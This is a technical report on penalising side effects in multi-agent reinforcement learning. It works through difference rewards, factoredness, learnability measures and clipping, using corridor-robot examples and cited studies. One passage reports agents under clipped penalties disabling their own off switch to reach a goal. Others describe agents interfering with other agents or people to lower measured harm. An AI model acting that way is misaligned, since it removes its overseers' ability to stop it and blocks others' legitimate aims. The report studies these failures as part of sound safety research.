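# Side-effect penalties for individual agents: tracking total harm while giving each agent a clear signal

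## Background: charging each agent for harm caused together

A side effect is an unwanted change that an artificial agent makes to its surroundings while carrying out its task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example, in which a designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room. The robot knocks over a vase of water in its way because the straight path is quickest and the reward does not depend on the vase. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) mentions a real case, in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and spread them through the house as it continued cleaning.

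Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a number (the reward) and shift towards whatever earns more of it. A designer can take reward away for broken vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and no designer can list every such thing in advance. A reward that covers only the task implicitly treats everything else as worth nothing, so a tiny gain on the task can outweigh any amount of damage. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task. Designers know the task, so they can usually write the first part. They are more likely to make errors in the second, because it has to cover everything that might go wrong beyond the task.

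Many researchers therefore penalise change in general, as a rough stand-in for the second part. Lindner and colleagues give the usual form:

R = R_spec − λ · d(s, b)

Here R_spec is the reward the designer wrote down, s is the current state of the world, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s is from b, and λ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of deviation. The choice of baseline matters when other agents are present. Amodei and colleagues noted that if b is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every change, including changes other agents make, so it has a reason to resist those changes. A more sensible baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had stayed passive. Comparing the actual world with how it would have been without one agent's actions is also the main tool for dividing harm among many agents.

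The penalty has to be added to a task reward. *RLVP* (2026) reports a sweep in which training on a penalty alone drove task success to zero on every random seed, because the agents learned to avoid the penalty by doing nothing useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a penalty for actions that greatly change an agent's ability to pursue other goals, and replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts during operation. This gives guarantees on how often violations occur.

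### Whom to charge

All of this assumes one agent and one penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues listed the case of several agents among their open questions, since feedback may reveal that a joint action did harm, but the designer still has to work out whose action was responsible. Sometimes no single action was. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes warehouse robots that carry shelves. Each robot does its job well and gets in nobody's way when it works alone, but when several take large shelves through the same narrow corridor at once, people can't get through.

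The same question arises with teams of language models. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses a team of three agents, where one plans an analysis, one queries a database and one interprets the results. The team receives a single score between 0 and 1. A successful run may still contain redundant messages, so a trainer who marks every message in it as correct does not penalize free-riding.

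An example with two robots, A and B, shows what makes a good charge. Each robot can take a corridor shared with people or a slower detour that harms nobody. One robot in the corridor does harm of 1, but two do a total harm of 4 because they nearly block it. The time saved by taking the corridor is worth 2 to each robot. These numbers are made up for illustration.

Suppose the designer charges each robot for the whole harm. If B is already in the corridor and A joins it, A gains 2 in time and its charge rises by 3, from 1 to 4. A is worse off by 1, and so is the warehouse as a whole, which gains the same time and suffers the same extra harm. A's signal is *factored*, meaning that whenever A alone changes its behaviour, its signal and the system-level quantity move in the same direction. But A's charge is hard to interpret. A charge of 1 might mean that A took the corridor alone, or that A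 took the detour while B took the corridor. With fifty robots, most of the changes in A's charge would come from what other robots did.

Now suppose the designer charges each robot only for the harm it would do by itself, which is 1 in the corridor and 0 on the detour. A can learn this in a few trials, whatever B is doing. Such a signal is *learnable*, meaning that it depends strongly on the agent's own behaviour and weakly on that of others. But when B is in the corridor, A still gains 2 and is charged only 1, so A goes in, even though this lowers the warehouse's total by 1. B goes in for the same reason. The total is then 0 (4 in time saved minus 4 in harm), whereas a single robot in the corridor would have given 1.

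The whole-harm charge is factored but hard to learn from, while the stand-alone charge is easy to learn from but not factored with respect to the full objective.

### Where the two criteria come from

Both terms come from work at NASA's Ames Research Center in the late 1990s. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) wanted to control large systems with little or no central communication, such as satellite constellations or the routers of a data network. They assumed that each component would run its own reinforcement learning algorithm and that the designer had a "world utility", a function that rates the history of the whole system. They then had to decide what reward each component should learn from.

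The simplest choice is to give every component the world utility itself, which is called a team game. It is factored by definition. In a large system, though, the effect of one component's action is lost among the effects of all the others, which Wolpert and Tumer described as a problem of signal and noise. Tumer and Wolpert's later overview, *A Survey of Collectives*, compares a team game to paying employees in stock options. Options tie the employee's interest to the company's, but they work better in small companies than in large ones, where few employees can see how their own work affects the share price.

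Their alternative was to subtract from the world utility what it would have been if the component's state were fixed at some value, such as zero. They called the result the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. A companion paper, *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, describes it as factored, like the world utility, "but far more learnable".

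Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compared three rewards in a simulated bar-attendance problem. Each of 168 agents picked one night of the week to attend, and a night was worth most with six people there. The agents learned from one of three rewards: an equal share of the value of their own night, the value of the whole week, or the difference their own attendance made to the week's value. The learning algorithm and its settings were the same for all three. Averaged over 50 runs, agents that learned from the difference reached the best possible result, those that learned from the weekly total did worse, and those that received equal shares did worst. The order was the same whether all seven nights counted or only one.

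This work dealt with network throughput, scientific data and enjoyable evenings, not with harm such as broken vases. Wolpert and Tumer did write of side effects, for instance when a router's choice causes a bottleneck elsewhere, but they meant a loss in the performance they were trying to maximise. Rustagi and Saisubramanian later went part of the way towards applying the criteria to harm when they divided a joint side-effect penalty among robots, with a modified difference reward as one of the methods they compared. The mathematics carries over easily because the function can rate damage instead of throughput. But a function that rates damage typically has a different shape, and the shape matters a good deal.

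### The corridor, with n robots

Each of n robots chooses a route. Let x_i be 1 if robot i takes the corridor and 0 if it takes the detour, and let k be the number of robots in the corridor. Total harm, H, measures all the side effects the robots cause together, and here it depends only on k. Each robot's task value depends only on its own route. Rustagi and Saisubramanian make the same assumption about their robots' tasks. The full objective, G, is the sum of the task values minus H.

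That subtraction needs harm and task value to be in the same units, so H already includes the scale λ. This is difficult in practice. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that balancing harm against task value depends on how much harm users will tolerate, and is especially hard when the task and side effects have different units.

Harm can grow with k in several ways. The table gives four, with simple numbers chosen for illustration.

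| Robots in the corridor (k) | Additive: k | Growing faster than k: k² | Levelling off: log(k + 1) | All-or-nothing: 10 if k is 3 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.39 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 1.61 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1.79 | 10 |

Harm is additive when the amount each robot causes doesn't depend on the others, as with scuff marks on a floor. Squared harm suits crowding, where each new robot adds more harm than the one before, as with robots A and B. All-or-nothing harm occurs only once the number of robots reaches a threshold. If people can squeeze past two robots but three block the way completely, a fourth adds no harm.

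Rustagi and Saisubramanian use the levelling-off shape in their experiments, with extra scaling factors, because eleven robots block a corridor hardly more than ten do. With the natural logarithm in the table, the first robot adds 0.69 to the harm and the eleventh adds 0.09. This describes a full corridor well but fits poorly with their other premise, that a robot on its own does little or no harm, because under a logarithm the first robot always adds more than any later one. The threshold and the square fit that premise better. A designer who picks a harm function for its behaviour at high numbers should also check what it implies for one robot.

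Each robot i learns from its task value minus a per-agent penalty, p_i. For both H and p_i, higher is worse. Wolpert and Tumer wrote everything as utilities to maximise, so their formulas appear here with the sign reversed. Three penalties recur in this report. The example used to compare them has squared harm and three robots in the corridor, including robot i, so H = 9.

Under the **shared penalty**, every robot pays the whole of H, so robot i pays 9, and so does any robot on the detour. Under the **own-effect penalty**, each robot pays for the harm it would cause if it were alone, so robot i pays 1. The **difference penalty** is H minus the harm that would have occurred with robot i's behaviour replaced by a fixed alternative:

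p_i = H(actual routes) − H(same routes, but robot i takes the alternative)

If robot i took the detour instead, the two robots left in the corridor would do harm of 4, so robot i's charge is 9 − 4 = 5. This is the wonderful life utility expressed as a charge. The same subtraction has since become a standard way to assign credit, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as the way to estimate each agent's contribution when a team of AI agents succeeds or fails.

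The difference penalty seems to solve part of A and B's problem. It is factored, because the term it subtracts doesn't depend on what robot i does. It also removes some of the noise, since a robot on the detour gets no penalty however crowded the corridor is. But the penalty for a robot in the corridor still depends on the others: it is 1 if the robot is alone, 3 if one other robot is there, and 5 if two are.

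Wolpert and Tumer showed that some of this dependence is unavoidable in general. Suppose that two agents each choose a positive or negative number, and the world utility is the product of the two. A perfectly learnable reward for the first agent depends only on its own number. But whether a higher number helps the system depends on the sign of the other agent's number, so any such reward will sometimes reward a change that lowers the world utility. The corridor is a milder case because one more robot there never reduces the harm, though how much it adds can depend on which other robots are there. How far can a single penalty be both factored and learnable, and what prevents it from being fully both?

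## Check that the penalty moves with total harm

Factoredness is the easier of the two properties to check. A designer needs only the formulas for p_i and H, and can check it on paper before any robot starts learning.

Let a and b be two things robot i could do, and let o stand for what all the other robots do. The penalty is factored with respect to harm if, for every choice of a, b and o, the two differences

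p_i(a, o) − p_i(b, o)  and  H(a, o) − H(b, o)

have the same sign. Zero counts as a sign here, so a switch that leaves the harm unchanged must leave the charge unchanged too.

The formal theory gets there through a quantity called *intelligence*, which has little to do with the everyday word. It is the percentile rank of the move an agent made, among all the moves it could have made while everyone else did the same thing:

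N_i = the share of agent i's possible moves that would have scored no higher than its actual move

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, write this as an integral, so that some moves can carry more weight than others, and illustrate it with a value of 0.6. A robot with five equally weighted routes scores 0.6 if two are worse than the one it took, because its own route also counts. A score of 1 means it had no better move. For a penalty, lower is better, so the ranking uses −p_i.

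A signal is factored if each of the agent's moves always has the same percentile whether the moves are ranked by the agent's own signal or by the system-level quantity. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, proved that this is equivalent to the same-sign condition. One move has a higher percentile than another exactly when it has a higher score, so two signals agree on every percentile if and only if they put the moves in the same order.

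Only the order matters, which leaves a lot of freedom. By Wolpert's second theorem, p_i is factored with respect to H if and only if, for each fixed o, p_i is a strictly increasing function of H. The function can differ for each o. For example, a penalty that equals H when few other robots are around and 50H + 7 when there are many would still be factored.

The most useful cases come from subtraction. Let D(o) be any quantity that depends only on what the other robots do, and set p_i = H(a, o) − D(o). If robot i switches from b to a while the others carry on as before, its charge changes by

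[H(a, o) − D(o)] − [H(b, o) − D(o)] = H(a, o) − H(b, o).

D(o) cancels because o is the same both times. The penalty and the harm therefore change by the same amount and in the same direction. The shared penalty sets D(o) to 0. The difference penalty sets it to the harm that would occur if robot i took the detour. That harm depends only on o because the designer fixed the detour as the alternative in advance. The choice of D affects how easily robot i can learn, but the penalty moves with total harm either way.

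### What the robots settle on

Suppose every robot's signal is factored with respect to some system-level quantity, and the robots reach a Nash equilibrium, where no robot can improve its own signal by changing only its own behaviour. Then no robot can improve the system-level quantity that way either, because doing so would also improve its own signal.

Game theorists call a closely related class of games potential games. *On the implementation of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (2023) defines them as games with a single function of all players' moves such that, whenever one player alone changes its move, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the function does. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) describes each one as a game in which all players get the same payoff, plus a term for each player that the player's own choice can't affect. H minus D(o) has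 the same structure. *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games* (2016) notes that adding such a term doesn't change any player's best responses or the Nash equilibria. Robots that take turns improving their own signals must also eventually stop, because each improvement raises the common function, which can't rise forever when there are finitely many combinations of routes.

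The agents may still settle on a poor joint outcome, though. The early NASA papers were imprecise about this. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, for example, says that optimal global behaviour corresponds to a Nash equilibrium. Tumer and Wolpert are more careful in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, where they explain that at an equilibrium no agent can raise the world utility by changing alone, but several agents changing together might.

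Suppose, for example, that harm levels off as in the earlier table and the corridor is worth only 0.5 to each of five robots. The first robot to enter an empty corridor would gain 0.5 but add 0.69 to the harm, so it stays out. Two robots entering together would still lose slightly (a gain of 1.0 against harm of 1.10). Three would gain more than the harm they add, and all five would reach a G of 0.71, the highest possible. But the empty corridor, with a G of 0, is also an equilibrium, and no factored signal gives any single robot a reason to enter alone.

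*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) shows how bad this can get with marginal-cost road tolls, which charge each driver for the delay they add for others. If traffic is a continuous flow in which no single driver matters, every equilibrium under these tolls is optimal. With a countable number of drivers, some equilibrium is still optimal, but the worst equilibrium across all networks in the class is worse relative to the optimum than it is without tolls. Those worst cases use networks that change with the number of drivers. Earlier work found that on a fixed network, the tolls become optimal as the number of drivers grows, so the worst-case result is less of a concern for a designer with a large fleet in one building.

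One remedy is to combine learning with search. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had agents pack 20 items into as few bins as possible, with one agent choosing the bin for each item. With a difference signal alone, 64% of runs ended within one bin of the best solution. This rose to 72% when a central process also accepted or rejected the agents' joint proposals, occasionally accepting a worse one. The average result barely changed (3.52 bins against 3.32, with error margins of about 0.2), so this experiment is only weak evidence for the extra step.

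*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* rejects a stronger-sounding condition that a designer might prefer because the definition covers only one agent's change at a time. Under this condition, any change that improves every agent's signal at once must also improve the system. Signals that add up to the world utility satisfy it automatically, and the equal-shares reward in the bar problem was a signal of this kind. Agents that learned from that reward spread themselves evenly over the week, so every night was overcrowded and the weekly reward in a typical run was 3.25. Agents that learned from the difference reward reached 13.05, with six agents going to the bar on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

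The definition doesn't rule out the very bad evening those 132 agents had. Wolpert and Tumer wrote in their introduction to the field that an agent in a factored system can't lower world utility by improving its own utility, but it can do any amount of damage to the utilities of other agents.

### Adding the task

A penalty that is factored with respect to harm can still give a very bad result once a task reward is added. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are ten robots, that each robot using the corridor gets a task reward of 8, and that the harm is k² when k robots use it. The full objective is then G = 8k − k².

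| Robots in the corridor (k) | Task value | Total harm | G | Own-effect penalty, each | Difference penalty, each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 24 | 9 | 15 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 | 48 | 36 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| 8 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| 10 | 80 | 100 | −20 | 1 | 19 |

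The own-effect penalty passes the test for harm. Whenever a robot enters the corridor, total harm rises and that robot's penalty rises from 0 to 1. (With all-or-nothing harm it would fail this test, because a lone robot does no harm and gets no penalty, while the third robot to enter does harm of 10.) But a robot that gains 8 and is penalized 1 will always enter. When all ten do, G is −20, worse than if none had entered.

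Under the difference penalty, a robot that finds m others in the corridor receives a penalty of (m + 1)² − m² = 2m + 1. The fourth robot's penalty is 7, which leaves it a net gain of 1. A fifth robot's penalty would be 9, so it takes the detour. The robots therefore stop at four, where G is 16, the highest value in the table. They can't settle at any other number, because with squared harm each robot adds more harm than the one before. The shared penalty also rises by 2m + 1 when a robot enters, so the robots stop at four under it too. If the harm were split equally among the robots in the corridor, seven or eight would enter.

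When the fourth robot enters, the charge for each of the other three rises from 5 to 7. Together those three lose 6, while the newcomer gains 1 and G rises by 1. This is a small example of Wolpert and Tumer's warning. It isn't a flaw in the penalty, because the robots' charges don't have to add up to the total harm, and so their losses don't have to either.

To see what p_i must look like in general, assume that robot i's behaviour doesn't affect the other robots' task rewards. When robot i switches from b to a, let Δr be the change in its task reward r_i, Δp the change in its charge and ΔH the change in total harm. Then:

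- the robot's own signal, r_i − p_i, changes by Δr − Δp
- the full objective, G, changes by Δr − ΔH

If Δp equals ΔH, the robot's signal and G change by the same amount. If Δp is smaller than ΔH, some task reward puts Δr between them, and the robot then gains by a move that lowers G. This happened with the own-effect penalty. With four robots already in the corridor, Δp was 1 and ΔH was 9, so the fifth robot would have gained by lowering G at any task value between 1 and 9, and the value was 8. If Δp is larger than ΔH, a task reward between them makes the robot reject a move that would raise G. So the robot's signal agrees with G for every task reward only if Δp = ΔH for every pair of behaviours and every o.

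Now fix one reference behaviour c, such as the detour, and compare everything else with it. The condition becomes

p_i(a, o) = H(a, o) + [p_i(c, o) − H(c, o)].

The bracket doesn't contain a, so the penalty must be total harm plus a term that robot i can't affect. This is the same family as H minus D(o). When harm was the only term, any increasing function of H worked. With an arbitrary task reward added, the only functions that still work are those that add a constant to H for each o. The penalty must now change by the same amount as total harm, not just in the same direction, which is the condition for a potential game.

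Requiring this for every possible task reward is a strong demand, and a weaker condition is enough for a designer who knows the rewards. If the corridor is worth 8 to every robot, a rule that gives no penalty to robots with at most three others in the corridor and a penalty of 100 to robots with more will also limit the number to four. But if the value rises to 12, the best number becomes six. The difference penalty then allows six robots without any adjustment, while the hand-made rule still allows only four.

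The check also relies on the assumption that a robot doesn't affect the other robots' task rewards. This assumption fails if robots delay each other in the corridor, because a robot that enters then lowers the others' task rewards. The designer then has to count that loss in H or compute the difference from G instead. Rustagi and Saisubramanian leave settings with tightly coupled tasks to future work.

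### The weight on the penalty

A penalty with the right shape but the wrong weight fails in the same way as the own-effect penalty. Multiplying the difference penalty by w gives each robot a penalty of w(2m + 1), which is still factored with respect to harm for any positive w. At double weight, two robots enter and G is 12. At half weight, eight enter and G is 0. At a tenth of the proper weight, all ten enter and G is −20, as under the own-effect penalty. In this example, setting the weight too low reduces G much more than setting it too high, because each extra robot adds more harm than the one before, while the task value lost by keeping a robot out is always 8.

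Any weight between about 0.89 and 1.14 gives the best result, but a designer searching by trial may miss that range. Lindner and colleagues describe the common practice of starting with a high weight λ and reducing it until the agent behaves as desired. They object that, with a fixed step size, the weight can jump straight from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it is unsafe. The problem is less severe in the corridor. Starting at a weight of 10 and halving it each time gives zero, one, two, three and then six robots. The procedure skips four, but it passes through a G of 15.

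Rustagi and Saisubramanian avoid the weight by ranking the objectives. Each robot first finds the behaviours that are best for its task, or within some permitted slack of the best, and then picks the one with the lowest penalty. Only the order of the penalties matters, so a penalty that is factored with respect to harm alone is enough, but the robots can't trade one objective off against the other. If the slack is below 8, the detour is never permitted and all ten robots use the corridor. If it is 8 or more, every robot takes the detour and G is 0. No common slack gives four. Rustagi and Saisubramanian similarly found in their simulations that some harm could remain even after every agent had updated its policy, because avoiding it would have meant doing the task less than optimally.

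### Should a robot earn anything for preventing harm by others?

So far, we have assumed that a designer wants the penalty to rise and fall with total harm, including harm that other agents were about to cause.

Suppose five robots have set off for the corridor. Robot A is on the detour, and it can park its shelf across the robots' entrance without losing anything itself, while people still get in by another door. Parking would reduce the harm from 25 to 0. Any penalty of the form H minus D(o) would also fall by 25, so A parks. The other five lose 8 each, and G falls from 15 to 0.

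Part of the problem is that A has now affected the other robots' tasks, contrary to an assumption in the derivation. If the designer penalized A for its effect on all of G, A would lose 15 by parking and would drive on. This fix works as long as G includes everything of value that the others were doing, which it might for warehouse robots but usually won't for people.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) includes a small test of this kind, in which a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal square in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone. Agents whose penalty measured how far their options had shrunk since the start of the episode took it off the belt, as Amodei and colleagues had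 warned of a starting-state baseline. The problem went away when the penalty used a do-nothing baseline instead.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by the same group, turned this into a definition. An agent has an *interference incentive* if, when the task reward is removed and only the side-effect term remains, some policy does better than the default course of action, such as doing nothing. The difference penalty creates this incentive whenever an agent can push harm below its default level. For example, Robot A's penalty is 0 if it drives on and −25 if it parks, so it has an incentive to park.

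The obvious fix is to clip the penalty at zero:

p_i = max(0, H(a, o) − H(c, o))

where c is the default. The default now has a charge of 0, and since no behaviour can have a lower one, the interference incentive is gone. The 2020 method has the same effect in deterministic environments, where its authors prove that no policy beats the default. Their justification is about responsibility. A default course of action can have bad outcomes, but the agent doesn't cause them, so they don't count as its side effects.

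Clipping changes nothing in the plain corridor, because an extra robot there never reduces the harm. It matters when robots can reduce harm. Suppose a fallen crate in the corridor causes a harm of 5, and a passing robot would lose 2 in time by moving it. Moving it would raise G by 3. The robot moves the crate under the unclipped difference penalty, because doing so lowers its penalty by 5. If the penalty is clipped, it stays at 0 either way, and the robot drives past. The clipped penalty is therefore unfactored, and the guarantee about equilibria no longer holds, so the warehouse can settle into a state that any one robot could improve.

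Whether a robot still has a reason to clean up after *itself* depends on when the clipping happens. If the designer compares the whole task with the default, a robot that knocks over a crate and puts it back gets no penalty, while one that leaves it there gets a penalty of 5. If the designer clips at each step, the robot is penalized when the crate falls and gets nothing back for lifting it. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give a related case, in which an agent opens the door to go shopping and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With a step-by-step baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. A baseline that runs from the start of the task gives the agent a reason to close the door.

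Some impact penalties instead take the absolute value of the change, so they penalize an agent for making things better as well as worse. That seems wrong for a penalty on harm. In another of the 2018 tests, the agent's task was to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. With a do-nothing baseline that started at the beginning of the episode, every absolute-value penalty led the agent to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. But clipping did worse when the agent could disable its own off switch to reach its goal. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the same baseline, the clipped penalties let it do so and the absolute-value ones did not. Staying switched on only adds to what an agent can do later, and a clipped penalty ignores additions.

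The argument for leaving the penalty unclipped is that the designer cares about total harm, and some of the best things an agent could do are things nobody asked for. Lindner and colleagues use the example of a chemical plant's controller that discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide. The controller should use it, but a penalty on all change discourages it from doing so. The argument for clipping is that H is never complete. An agent rewarded for every reduction in measured harm will look for reductions everywhere, and the easiest way to get one is often to stop other people from doing things.

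Whether to clip the penalty depends on what the agents can do and whose purposes the designer has included in G. If robots share a floor only with other robots, and G includes all their tasks, the unclipped penalty looks better, provided the designer computes it from G. If robots can get in the way of people, clipping seems the safer default, and the designer can add an ordinary task reward for the few repairs the warehouse needs. The robots would then miss some good deeds that the designer didn't foresee. According to Lindner and colleagues, how to allow the desired offsetting and prevent the rest is still unsolved.

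### Weighing other agents' returns

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) starts from others' interests instead of a measure of harm. The agent receives its own reward multiplied by a "caring coefficient" α₁. When it finishes, it also receives an estimate of the future returns of whoever uses the environment next, multiplied by a second coefficient α₂. With one other agent and both coefficients at 1, this is close to the shared signal, because the agent learns from the sum of the two returns and its signal is factored with respect to that sum.

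The method rewards help as well as penalising harm. In one simulated kitchen, the next cook wanted to bake, and the agent took an extra step to turn on the oven, which saved the cook two steps. In another, the next cook had an allergy, and the agent took two extra steps to disinfect the kitchen. An agent that considered only what it could do there later itself cleaned up without disinfecting, so the next cook couldn't start.

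The coefficients behave much like the weight w. In a world where agents build boxes in a locked factory, an agent with α₂ = 0 left with the only key. With a small α₂, it returned the key on its way out, giving up little or no reward. With a large α₂, it also carried materials to the factory for the second agent, and the two agents' average reward fell.

A high coefficient can also bring back the policing problem. In another experiment, three agents take turns crossing a grid. The second agent has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 if anyone walks through it. When that agent's coefficient is 1, the first agent walks around the garden. When it is 10, the first agent gives up 50 to build a fence, which it would not do if the coefficients were equal. The fence forces the third agent to take the long way round as well. If the fence prevents only one crossing, the first agent has lost 50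 to save the second agent 20, and the third agent's extra steps add to the total loss.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also offer a clipped version, in which the agent gets no credit for leaving anyone better off than at the start. They clip separately for each possible value function. In one test, six agents wanted to play with a doll. The unclipped agent left the doll close to most of the others. The clipped agent left it where it had been, because moving it would have made one of them worse off and gains to the rest couldn't offset that. Clipping total harm, H, as a single number does allow gains to some people to offset losses to others.

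*Be Considerate* doesn't settle the corridor case, because the other agents follow fixed policies and act only after the first has finished, so two robots never do harm by being somewhere at the same time. Rustagi and Saisubramanian adapted the method to simultaneous action by combining each robot's task reward with a term for the joint penalty minus that robot's own share of the blame. In a trial with two real robots, these "considerate" robots were in harmful states 46.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for robots that ignored side effects. Leaving out a robot's own share of the blame is a major departure from the original idea, so the result is better evidence about that adaptation than about weighing other agents' returns.

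## Measure how clearly each agent can see its own effect

A penalty can pass every check in the previous section and still be nearly useless to a robot that learns by trial and error. The shared penalty also depends on what all the other robots did that day, so a robot can only learn that the corridor brings a higher penalty by averaging over many days. The number of days it needs depends on how large its own effect on the penalty is compared with everyone else's, which a designer can estimate before training starts.

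### From opacity to learnability

In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer measured this with a quantity they called *opacity*. Take what the agents actually did, together with some alternative joint behaviour, and compare two changes in agent i's signal:

opacity = average over alternatives of |change if everyone else switches| ÷ |change if only agent i switches|

An opacity of zero means that the signal depends only on the agent's own move. Wolpert and Tumer also proved that an agent's expected intelligence, the percentile rank from the previous section, can't exceed 1 − K, where K is at most the expected opacity. Low opacity therefore keeps this upper bound close to 1. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will get near the bound, although they report that the bound is usually tight in practice.

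The formula fails for agents that sometimes make no difference to the harm. For example, if harm is all-or-nothing and four robots are in the corridor, one of them can leave without changing the harm, so the formula divides by zero.

By 2003, Tumer and Wolpert had turned the fraction over and were taking averages before dividing. They called the result *learnability*. For two moves a and b, it is

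learnability = |mean charge after a − mean charge after b| ÷ √(variance of the charge for a given move, averaged over agent i's moves)

The top of the ratio is the signal, or how much the agent's own choice affects the charge on average. The bottom is the noise, or how much the charge varies while the agent keeps doing the same thing. Wolpert derived the ratio as a summary of the full distribution of the difference between what the agent might receive after one move and after another. The summary is accurate when switching to a different charge only shifts or stretches those distributions. It is less reliable for a charge that is nearly always 0 and occasionally enormous.

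Lawson and Wolpert's *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* uses a simpler version for agents that each set a continuous quantity. It divides the slope of the signal in the agent's own direction by its slope in all the other directions together. Suppose each robot chooses what fraction of its trips go through the corridor, and harm is the square of the sum of these fractions. With n robots, the ratio for the shared penalty is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.33 for ten robots and 0.10 for a hundred.

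In their experiment, agents adjusted control voltages on simulated circuits with randomly connected parts until the circuit did arithmetic. On small circuits, agents that all learned from the circuit's total error beat simulated annealing, a standard search method that tries random changes. On a large circuit with 200 settings, they did only marginally better than simulated annealing. Agents with a difference signal did considerably better.

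*Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (Agogino and Tumer, 2008) gives a measure that can be calculated for a single situation. It divides how much an agent's signal changes when that agent moves to an alternative by how much it changes when the others do. Suppose five robots are in the corridor and harm is the square of the number of robots there. Under the shared penalty, robot i's charge would fall from 25 to 16 whether it or another robot left, so the ratio is 1. Under the difference penalty, its charge would fall from 9 to 0 if it left and from 9 to 7 if another robot did, so the ratio is 4.5. The ratio depends on the alternative chosen, and calculating it for one situation doesn't show how often such situations occur. In a simulation of exploring rovers, the measure let Agogino and Tumer pick out good rewards about a hundred times faster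 than running the full simulation.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) uses a measure from information theory, the number of bits an agent's return reveals about the action it took. When ten robots each enter the corridor half the time, one shared charge carries about 0.08 bits about whether robot i entered, out of a possible 1. The difference penalty carries the full bit, because the charge is 0 on the detour and at least 1 in the corridor. By this measure, it looks as clear as the own-effect penalty, even though its size still varies with the number of other robots in the corridor. The paper also cautions that the measure is an expected value, so it doesn't show how the information is spread over states and actions.

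### What the measures leave out

If a designer doubles a penalty, the signal and the noise both double, so none of these measures changes, but a learner may behave quite differently. Many learning algorithms choose partly at random, with a "temperature" that sets the amount of randomness, and multiplying the signal by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. Wolpert's result that higher learnability leads to better choices therefore holds only when the signal is suitably scaled. He warns that switching to a difference signal without rescaling it can make performance substantially worse. When learnability is high, though, a wider range of scales works.

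*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to teams of language models and defines opacity differently, as the variance of an agent's signal over its teammates' actions. This measure depends on the signal's scale. Halving a penalty cuts its opacity to a quarter without making anything easier to learn, and a penalty of zero has zero opacity, the best possible score. The definition is therefore useful only for comparing signals in which the agent's own effect is the same size.

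The measures also don't show whether the signal discourages harm. A penalty of 1 for taking the detour and 0 for taking the corridor is perfectly learnable, but it teaches every robot to take the corridor, which is the harmful choice.

### Ten robots and a hundred

The 2003 ratio is easy to calculate for the corridor. Suppose harm is k² and each of ten robots enters independently with probability one half. Robot i receives a single penalty. Let m be the number of other robots in the corridor, which has mean 4.5 and variance 2.25.

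Under the shared penalty, robot i pays (m + 1)² in the corridor and m² on the detour. The gap is 2m + 1, which averages 10. For the noise, write m as 4.5 + x, where x varies symmetrically around zero. Then:

- on the detour, the charge is 20.25 + 9x + x², with a variance of 81 × 2.25 + 9 = 191.25
- in the corridor, the charge is 30.25 + 11x + x², with a variance of 121 × 2.25 + 9 = 281.25

The 9 at the end of each sum is the variance of x². Because x is symmetric, x and x² are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The average variance is 236.25 and its square root is 15.4, so the learnability is 10 ÷ 15.4 = 0.65.

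The difference penalty here uses "absent" as the fixed alternative, which, like the detour, does no harm. Robot i's penalty is 2m + 1 in the corridor and 0 on the detour, so the average gap is again 10. The variance is 4 × 2.25 = 9 in the corridor and 0 on the detour, for an average of 4.5. The learnability is 10 ÷ √4.5 = 4.71.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of robots, and for additive harm, where H = k.

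| Robots | Shared penalty, squared harm | Difference penalty, squared harm | Shared penalty, additive harm | Difference penalty, additive harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.79 | 2.83 | 2.00 | no noise |
| 10 | 0.65 | 4.71 | 0.67 | no noise |
| 100 | 0.20 | 14.2 | 0.20 | no noise |

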